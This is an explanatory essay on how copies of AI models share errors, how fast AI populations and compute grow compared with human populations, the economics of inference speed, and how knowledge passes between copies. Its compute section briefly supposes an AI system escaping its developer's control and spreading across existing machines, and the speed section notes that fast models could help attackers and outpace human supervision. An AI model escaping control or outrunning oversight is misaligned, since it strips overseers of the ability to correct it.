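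Agreement among copies can also make a conclusion look much more certain than it is. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a small model read a memo about a fictional company and estimated its revenue. With one estimate, a range designed to contain the true figure 95 percent of the time did so 94 percent of the time. Combining 32 estimates from the same memo as if they were independent made the range much too narrow, and it contained the true figure only 26 percent of the time. When 16 estimates came from 16 different sources of evidence, the range contained the true figure 93 percent of the time, so it is more useful to have copies examine different evidence than to have them all read the same thing.

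### Do copies also have the same ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness in open-ended work, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2.

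Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are a poor comparison because they mostly answer different requests. Two answers to the same request typically scored about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison.

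In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, about 80 percent of 750 metaphors compared time to a river. People have used that comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be. The evidence that models repeat themselves is good, but it doesn't establish that their answers are less varied than people's.

### How much variety can developers restore?

The simplest remedy is to give copies different instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 per topic, an increase that could have been chance. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. This reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate, but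 the ten were still worth only about two independent forecasters.

Different fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, might help too. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. In one larger model, preference tuning raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so skipping it would probably make the model less accurate. They didn't test fine-tuning designed to restore variety.

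Developers can also mix models from different companies, but these models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. When models were more accurate, their wrong answers matched more often, even if different companies had made them.

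Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Together, the models did no better than the best one alone. They were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure, depending on the task. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme result for stock-market predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96.

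| Study | Group | Independent voters it was worth |
|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 copies of one small model | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents from different small models | 2.2 |
| Beaumaster and Schrater | 3 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Beaumaster and Schrater | 3 different Claude models | 1.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 2.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 models from 3 companies | 1.03 |

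Beaumaster and Schrater calculated their figures from how often all three were wrong together, so those figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. Still, mixing models worked better than using copies of one model in both studies that compared the two.

Even a little variety can be valuable if answers can be checked reliably. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the best single model. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone could not show which one. In programming or mathematics, a test or a proof checker can often identify a correct answer, so a thousand attempts may be worth making even if 999 fail.

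## How fast an AI population can grow, compared with a human one

A human population grows through births, and each new person needs about two decades before doing skilled work. The number of running copies of a model grows when somebody adds chips or fits more copies onto existing ones. Computing capacity has recently more than doubled every year, while the world's population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year.

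### Foragers, farmers and the 1960s

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) estimates that the forager population in what is now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04 percent a year over thousands of years. European societies that were taking up farming grew at about the same rate. The estimates use radiocarbon dates, which give a rough record of ancient populations because more people leave more charcoal and bone behind.

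A population that grows at a steady rate *r* doubles in ln 2 / *r* years, where ln 2 is about 0.693:

0.693 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,700 years

Anthropologists have often found present-day forager populations growing by 1 percent a year or more. The average growth rate in ancient times was probably so low because famines and epidemics repeatedly wiped out the gains of better periods.

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, when death rates had fallen but birth rates had not yet followed. At that rate, a population doubles in about 35 years. Growth has since slowed to under 1 percent. Small groups have grown faster. The Hutterites, a farming sect in North America with about ten children per family, grew by roughly 4 percent a year between 1880 and 1950, doubling every 17 years. This is probably close to the fastest a human population can grow.

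### How fast computing capacity grows

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI data from October 2026 suggest a slower pace. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually do the same, because each year's new chips will make up 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold.

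Arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of how many copies a chip can run, because memory often runs out first. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measured the capacity to run agents, which are copies that use tools and work through a task in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The index behind the larger figure, described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

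Better software and smaller models also let the same money buy more work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years. After a year at that rate, the cost is about 8 percent of what it was, so the same budget buys roughly 13 times as much.

| Population or capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
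|---|---|---|
| Ancient foragers and early farmers | 0.04 percent | 1,700 years |
| World population, 1960s | 2 percent | 35 years |
| Hutterites, 1880–1950 | 4 percent | 17 years |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total AI computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 5–6 months |
| AI work of fixed quality per dollar | 13 times | 3 months |

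The last row already includes the effect of cheaper chips, so multiplying it by the growth in chip capacity would count that effect twice. Multiplying it by the growth in spending is safer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If spending kept rising and prices kept falling at those rates, the number of copies of a given ability that OpenAI could afford would grow about 28-fold in a year. The number grows more slowly if a developer uses some of the savings to run more capable models.

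### Copying and building

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that AI populations could change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries. People can copy software quickly and exactly wherever hardware is available, and companies can keep building hardware as long as the copies' work pays for it. If the AI population kept growing until an extra copy earned only what it cost to run, they argue, competition could push wages down to a level that would cover a machine's running costs but perhaps not a person's living costs.

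Starting copies on existing chips takes seconds or minutes, and a developer can enlarge the population overnight by switching chips from training to inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its compute for inference in 2025, so switching everything over would have more than doubled the number of copies. After that, the population could grow only as fast as the company got more chips or used them better. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might also spread quickly across existing machines, but further growth would depend on factories that people run.

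### How many workers is a fleet of chips?

Forecasters usually estimate an AI population by dividing the compute available by the compute one worker needs. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number is large because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy for a year. For example, a training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations uses as much compute as about 300 million copies that each perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for a year.

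Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Davidson assumed that training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, so the chips could do about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, they could produce three million tokens a second. If a person reads, writes and thinks at ten tokens a second, that is equivalent to 300,000 people.

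How the number of copies grows with bigger training runs depends on how much compute each token takes. Davidson assumed that a model with ten times the weights would also train on ten times the data. Training compute then rises a hundredfold and compute per token tenfold, so the chips used for training can run ten times as many copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms would keep compute per token flat. He based this partly on the fact that GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. On that assumption, the number of copies rises a hundredfold too. If compute per token instead rose as fast as training compute, the number of copies wouldn't grow.

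Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after AI reached human level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Both estimates are for future systems and depend heavily on how many tokens such a system would need to do a person's work.

The number of copies may also grow beyond what the chips from one training run can support. A company whose copies could do any remote job could outbid almost anyone for computing time, so it could rent much of the world's capacity. This would be harder if rivals had similar systems, or if a government kept the model on its own machines for security.

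### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI's central estimate in October 2025 was that OpenAI could already run 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that its GPT-5 model could do. The 90 percent interval was 400,000 to about 300 million.

The calculation starts with the number of tokens the company could generate in a day, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways:

- **From chips.** OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an NVIDIA chip.) They could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens.
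- **From usage.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers who connect their own software, that gives 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported 980 trillion a month, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so the median is probably the right order of magnitude.

The next step is to estimate how many tokens equal a human workday. People think at about 380 words a minute, according to the figure Epoch AI used, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours:

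19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a workday. Dividing 19 trillion by the workday figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The final estimate of 7 million lies near the middle of that range.

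A third method starts from the brain. If matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the number of workers is much smaller:

10<sup>25</sup> operations a day ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it about 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but its own figures give a factor of about 60. The two estimates differ partly because the brain method assumes every worker runs 24 hours a day. If each worker ran for eight hours a day, the same compute would supply about 350,000 workers.

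Most of the remaining gap comes from how much compute each method assumes per worker. A brain at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second uses 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. GPT-5 would use at most 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> for a day's software work, taking the top of Epoch AI's ranges for tokens and for operations per token. But the brain can do many things that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of compute, and the token methods leave those tasks out. The brain method may be more accurate for an AI that must do everything a person does, though nobody knows how much compute such a system would need.

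Seven million is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but a small fraction of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. It also far exceeds the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at on the order of 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. A population that multiplies by 2.5 each year grows 500-fold in just under seven years. At 2 percent a year, the rate world population growth reached in the 1960s, the same growth would take more than 300 years, and at the foragers' rate more than 15,000.

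### The 2026 estimate

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They calculated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Stewart reports that their estimate for the most capable models is about 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents.

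An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. The whole population would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

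The jump from 7 million to hundreds of millions is not a growth rate, because the two estimates measure different things. The older one covers one company's inference chips in 2025, while the newer one covers nearly all the chips produced over three years and assumes that none are used for training. Epoch AI's first estimate also counted how much work the tokens could do, whereas Li and Bye count only hours. In another calculation, Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the compute serves paying customers, in which case the paid AI workforce would supply as many hours as 28 to 140 million people.

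### Agents at work inside OpenAI

All of these estimates describe what chips could support, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures actual use. In mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. The ratio therefore more than tripled in under three months. It grew much faster than the world's chip supply because researchers gave agents more of their work and often ran several at once. By August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

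The people still directed much of the work. Over the six months before the report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. An agent-workday therefore measures running time, and its value depends on the job.

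OpenAI also warns that its overall research is unlikely to speed up as much as these measures suggest. As agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks they do badly take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work. A shortage of compute for experiments also limits progress, and more agents make that shortage worse.

Counting copies also doesn't account for the errors they share, and some jobs can't be divided because each step depends on the result of the last. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay explosive progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. These doubts apply much less to work that divides easily, such as answering customers or searching many programs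 for security flaws, where twice as many copies can do nearly twice as much.

### What limits the growth

Chip production is the most immediate limit on growth. Li and Bye base their estimate on memory shipments because manufacturers can't make AI chips faster than they get the memory for them. Delays in building data centres can also leave finished chips idle.

Electricity could become a tighter limit. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that tripling continued for seven more years, OpenAI alone would need over 4,000 gigawatts, more than the roughly 3,500 the whole world now uses on average. More efficient chips help somewhat. During 2025 the fleet's computing power grew 4.4-fold, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while its power draw grew 3.2-fold. But growth near this rate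 can last only for years, whereas foragers kept up their 0.04 percent growth for millennia.

Expanding an AI population also takes money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, the companies as a group would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors to keep expanding. Li and Bye calculate that the chips shipped through 2027 could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices if a fifth of them served paying customers. On their present trend, the leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

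Customers currently want more tokens than the chips can supply. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Li and Bye think there could also be a glut of agents if demand doesn't keep up with the new chips. Falling prices could make either a shortage or a glut more likely, since they attract more customers but reduce what each token earns.

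## Thinking faster: what sets the speed and what it buys

The microprocessor in Bostrom's comparison completes ten million cycles in the time a neuron takes to fire once. A machine that thought ten million times as fast as a person would get through a year of human thinking in about three seconds. No language model comes close to that speed. The fastest leading models write about 90 times as fast as a person thinks in words, and their advantage on real work is smaller because they need more words than a person does to complete the same task.

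Producing even one token takes far more than one processor cycle. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each weight. A chip does many of these operations at once, but each stage of the calculation needs the results of the previous stage.

A fairer comparison counts only the steps that must happen one after another. A brain can take about a hundred such steps a second, based on Yudkowsky's figure for neurons. Neuroscientists call this limit the "hundred-step rule". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, multiplies large tables of numbers about 320 times in succession for every token. At 200 tokens a second, that is 64,000 steps a second, or 640 times the brain's rate. But nobody knows how many of those steps are equivalent to one round of firing neurons, so the only way to learn how fast a model thinks is to time its output.

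### One token after another

A language model works out each token from all the tokens before it, including the ones it has just written, so it can't start on the 500th token of an answer until it has chosen the 499th.

Models read much faster than they write because the whole prompt is there from the start and the chips can process its tokens in parallel. Epoch AI timed how long several 2026 models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths. Based on its fitted curve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 18 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 850,000 tokens, so it reads around 47,000 tokens a second. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 40 hours to read the same prompt. The model normally writes only about 54 tokens a second, almost 900 times slower than it reads.

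Very long prompts slow some models down. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt increased GPT-5.6 Sol's wait by 0.14 seconds, but adding them to a million-token prompt increased it by 0.32 seconds. In the standard design, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows faster than the prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 took about 0.13 seconds longer for each extra 10,000 tokens at both lengths, which suggests a different design.

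Engineers can use fast reading to speed up writing, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, explains. In "speculative decoding", a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks the whole draft in one pass. It keeps tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and the small model drafts again. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, a pass yields an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one:

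(1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4

Erdil calculates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model, from 35 to 71 tokens a second at nearly the same cost per token.

### Why more chips stop helping

For every token, each of the chips that run a large model has to read its share of the weights from memory and do the arithmetic. It can do both at the same time, so only the slower of the two matters. The chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer before they can go on. In Erdil's model, therefore:

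time per token = communication delay + the larger of weight-reading time and arithmetic time

The simplest version, with *n* chips, is:

*t* = 8*Lh*(√*n* − 1) + max(*W* / *nM*, 2*Pb* / *nC*)

The first term is the communication delay, where *L* is the number of layers and *h* is the time a message takes to pass from one chip to the next, about a millionth of a second. The chips combine results four times per layer, and each time messages go twice around a ring of about √*n* chips, which gives the factor of 8. In the second term, *W* is the size of the weights in bytes and *M* is how many bytes a chip can read per second. In the third, *P* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of copies running together on the chips, and *C* is how many operations a chip can do per second.

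Adding chips leaves each one with fewer weights to read, but it lengthens the communication delay. When reading takes at least as long as the arithmetic, the total is shortest at:

*n* = (*W* / 4*LhM*)<sup>2/3</sup>

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and at two bytes per weight it takes up 140 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so *W*/*M* is 42 milliseconds, while 4*Lh* is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is about 133, which puts the best number of chips at 26. The formula gives these times for one token:

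| Chips | Communication | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 89 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

A developer with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies but can't make any one copy a hundred times faster. Erdil's fuller calculation includes delays that the simple formula leaves out, and it gives a top speed of 152 tokens a second for the same model, even with the weights compressed to one byte each.

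Bigger models are slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements for three sizes of its PaLM model fit this well: the shortest times were 4 milliseconds with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. By this rule, a model with a hundred times as many weights would take about ten times as long per token on the same type of chip. This gives some support to an objection Yudkowsky discusses, that the first very advanced AI might run slowly even on a large share of the world's computers. Developers can avoid some of the slowdown with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

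New chips of the same type don't help much either. Erdil finds that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by only about 25 percent per generation over three generations of NVIDIA chips. Computing capacity has been more than doubling every year, so the number of copies can grow far faster than the speed of each copy.

A different type of chip can increase speed much more. Cerebras (2026) makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. The circuits can read this memory at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times the rate of an H100, though the wafer is also dozens of times larger. Big models still need several wafers, but each wafer holds consecutive complete layers and passes its results to the next, which avoids most of the communication between chips that slows ordinary systems.

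### What speed costs

Running many copies together makes each token cheaper, because the chips read the weights once for all of them. In the simple version of Erdil's model, an H100 can do the arithmetic for about 300 copies in the time it takes to read the weights, so adding copies up to that number costs almost nothing and doesn't slow the others. In practice, each extra copy adds some time, because the chips must also read its working memory and send its results to one another. A provider that wants high speed therefore has to run fewer copies together, which makes each token more expensive because fewer copies share the cost of the hardware.

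Providers don't offer the highest speed their hardware allows because the last gains in speed are extremely expensive. With chips at $2 an hour each, Erdil calculates that a good compromise for Llama 3.1 405B is 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens, with 58 copies sharing eight chips. The maximum is 122 tokens a second, with one copy on 48 chips. That setup would cost $96 an hour and generate about 440,000 tokens an hour, or roughly $220 per million. Providers would never run the chips that way, since adding a few more copies would cut the cost per token by a large factor and hardly affect the speed.

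Customers pay a lot for speed. Erdil estimates that the speeds providers chose in 2024 made sense if the value of a token rose with roughly the cube of its speed, meaning that doubling the speed made each token about eight times as valuable.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) announced a programming model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. It was a smaller version of the company's main programming model, so users gave up some ability for the speed.

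That changed in August, when OpenAI offered selected customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). This was up to 14 times the Standard speed, which implies that Standard ran at around 54 tokens a second. Cerebras, which again supplied the chips, reports that the fast version has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the ordinary one.

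By October OpenAI had a similar service for a stronger model on more conventional chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Ultrafast runs at up to 8 times the speed of the Standard tier, and says OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on the chips. Harris doesn't give the speed in tokens, but Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second in live traffic for the tier between Standard and Ultrafast. If Standard is no faster than that, Ultrafast reaches at most about 670 tokens a second.

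According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the middle tier runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster than Standard, at twice the price. The other prices here come from *Flagship models*, an OpenAI price list from November 2026.

| Model and tier | Speed | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 tokens a second | $20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to 2.5 times Standard | $40 |
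| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 tokens a second | limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | at most about 84 tokens a second | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 tokens a second (median) | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times Standard | $300 |

Ultrafast for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs $120 per million tokens until the end of February 2027, three times the Standard price, and $240 after that. A company can thus buy several times the speed for three to six times the price, which it can't do with a human employee at any price.

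### How fast is that in human terms?

To count digital workers, Epoch AI put human thought at 380 words a minute, which is a little over 8 tokens a second. A model would be about 90 times faster at 750 tokens a second and more than six times faster at the Standard speed of 54.

This assumes that a model needs as many tokens as a person for the same work. An hour of thought at 8 tokens a second is about 30,000 tokens, but GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million on software tasks that take a person an hour. If the model has to write all of those tokens, the times are:

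| Speed | Task needing 100,000 tokens | Task needing 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens a second | 31 minutes | 5 hours |
| 750 tokens a second | 2 minutes | 22 minutes |

At 750 tokens a second, available only on the most expensive tier, the model generates the tokens for an hour of human work 3 to 27 times faster than a person does the work. At the Standard speed, it ranges from twice as fast to five times slower. Amodei's forecast of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed overlaps only with the upper part of the 750-token range.

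The token counts date from 2025, and newer models may need fewer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a newer model needed half as many, it would finish in half the time on the same hardware. But developers may instead let the model reason for longer, which would improve the answer and leave the time unchanged.

### Work that has to wait

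These times cover only the writing of tokens. An agent that fixes a program also has to run it, and may have to wait for a person to approve the change. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job does nothing for the rest. If a fraction *p* of the time goes to the part that becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

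In a research project that lasts 100 days, people might spend 40 days thinking and writing, 45 waiting for experiments and 15 waiting for answers from others. An AI that did the thinking and writing 27 times faster would finish the project in 61.5 days, only 1.6 times faster overall. Even if the thinking and writing were instant, the project would still take 60 days. Halving the time for experiments would save another 22.5 days, far more than any further increase in the speed of thought.

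The effect already shows up in office work. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol on the Ultrafast and Standard tiers. Ultrafast generated tokens up to 14 times faster, but finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster. On difficult exam questions, where generating tokens takes up more of the time, it was 6.9 times faster.

By Amdahl's formula, a 5.6-fold gain on the office tasks means that writing tokens originally took about 88 percent of the time. The other 12 percent didn't get faster, so it makes up about two-thirds of the total time on Ultrafast. Even if tokens were instant, these tasks would be less than nine times faster than they were originally. This split is approximate, because the figures come from a company that sells speed and the 14-fold speedup is a maximum.

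Once thinking is fast, though, it is worth speeding up everything else. While building Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that model speed was only part of the delay, and it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80 percent. Yudkowsky expected scientific instruments to speed up for the same reason. In his view, people have had little reason to build much faster ones while slow human brains were the main limit, but investment would shift to instruments if they became the limit.

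How much research could speed up depends on the field. Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on thinking, with astronomy, where doubling the speed of every astronomer would "just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time". Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which he takes as evidence that thinking is the main limit in most fields. But a laboratory that is open 40 hours a week could run its equipment for at most 168, about four times as long. A researcher who thought 27 times faster would soon use up those extra hours and then have to wait for the equipment, as astronomers do.

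Faster instruments also take time to build, as Yudkowsky concedes, but he argues that a superintelligence might get much more out of existing data. He suggested that if a mind could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular machines would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and such machines have not followed. This isn't a full test of his idea, because AlphaFold only predicts structures and human scientists still have to decide what to build with them. But it does suggest that many slow steps can remain after one problem is solved.

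### What extra copies can't replace

Speed matters most when each step depends on the one before. Suppose an investigation has 1,000 such steps and each takes 10,000 tokens. At 54 tokens a second, it takes a little over two days. At 750 tokens a second, it takes less than four hours. Running a million copies at the slower speed wouldn't shorten the two days, because only one copy at a time could do useful work.

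Yudkowsky thinks much of technology develops in chains like this. He points out that Intel never hired twice as many researchers to produce new chip generations twice as fast, presumably because later discoveries depended on earlier ones. Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries outside the company, a wait that more staff would not have removed either.

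Extra copies can sometimes save time even when steps must be done in order. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the limits of text generation, suggests running several short lines of reasoning at once and keeping the best, or preparing a response to each likely answer while the user is still typing. These methods work only if the next step is easy to guess or a short attempt is good enough.

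Speed can also decide a contest between opponents of similar ability. The essay's examples include a share trader who wins most trades by being a nanosecond faster, and a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's move and reacts before the throw is over. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar, its AI for playing the video game StarCraft, could act, since it could otherwise have won through speed alone.

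Large language models don't yet have that kind of reflex. According to Vercel, GPT-6 Astra's Fast tier takes a median of 1.1 seconds to produce its first token, whereas a person can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on. The essay argues that engineers could make models much faster by shrinking them, running chips at higher clock speeds or building a model's weights directly into the circuits. Combining many such improvements might cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to about a hundredth of a second, though that is a guess, and some of the changes would probably make the model less capable.

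For now, the extra speed helps in situations that unfold over minutes. When one of its systems fails, OpenAI uses Ultrafast to read the logs and help prepare a fix while the failure is still happening. The same speed would help an attacker trying to stay ahead of a network's defenders. It also makes AI systems harder to supervise. At 750 tokens a second, a single copy writes nearly 34,000 words a minute, which would take a person more than two hours to read.

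## Passing on what one copy has learned

People use imitation, speech, teaching and writing to pass on what they learn, and all of these are slow. Copies of a model can exchange changes to their weights, which brains cannot do. For now they do so almost entirely during training, rather than while customers are using them.

### What people can transmit

An apprentice who watches a potter picks up tacit knowledge, know-how that people have never written down and often can't. Many animals imitate too. About 10 percent of neurons in parts of the monkey brain respond both when a monkey does something with its hand and when it sees another monkey do the same, according to *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay on human evolution. Speech lets people describe things that nobody present can demonstrate, such as where to find water in a drought. A teacher can choose exercises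 and correct mistakes as they happen. Writing reaches people who never meet the author, but they can't ask the author to explain.

Linguists measure the information in speech in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and five bits are enough to pick among 32. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* covers 17 languages, in which a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits. People speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, at about eight syllables a second compared with five, so all 17 languages convey about 39 bits a second.

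Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the information rate of human behaviour as a whole at about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) uses typing to explain the low figure, which counts the typist's choice of key but not how hard they press it, because the force doesn't change the text. The figure for speech is probably higher because it still counts much of what a listener could guess from the meaning.

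At 39 bits a second, someone who listened to speech for eight hours a day for 20 years would hear about 8 billion bits. Hearing a skill described also isn't enough to learn it. A violinist can describe good bowing in an hour, but the student needs years of practice to do it.

This is slow, but evolution is much slower. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for natural selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The inputs are guesses, but culture would still be much faster if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

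### How small groups lose skills

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around 12,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians lost a series of valuable technologies over the next 8,000 years or so, probably including bone tools, nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing.

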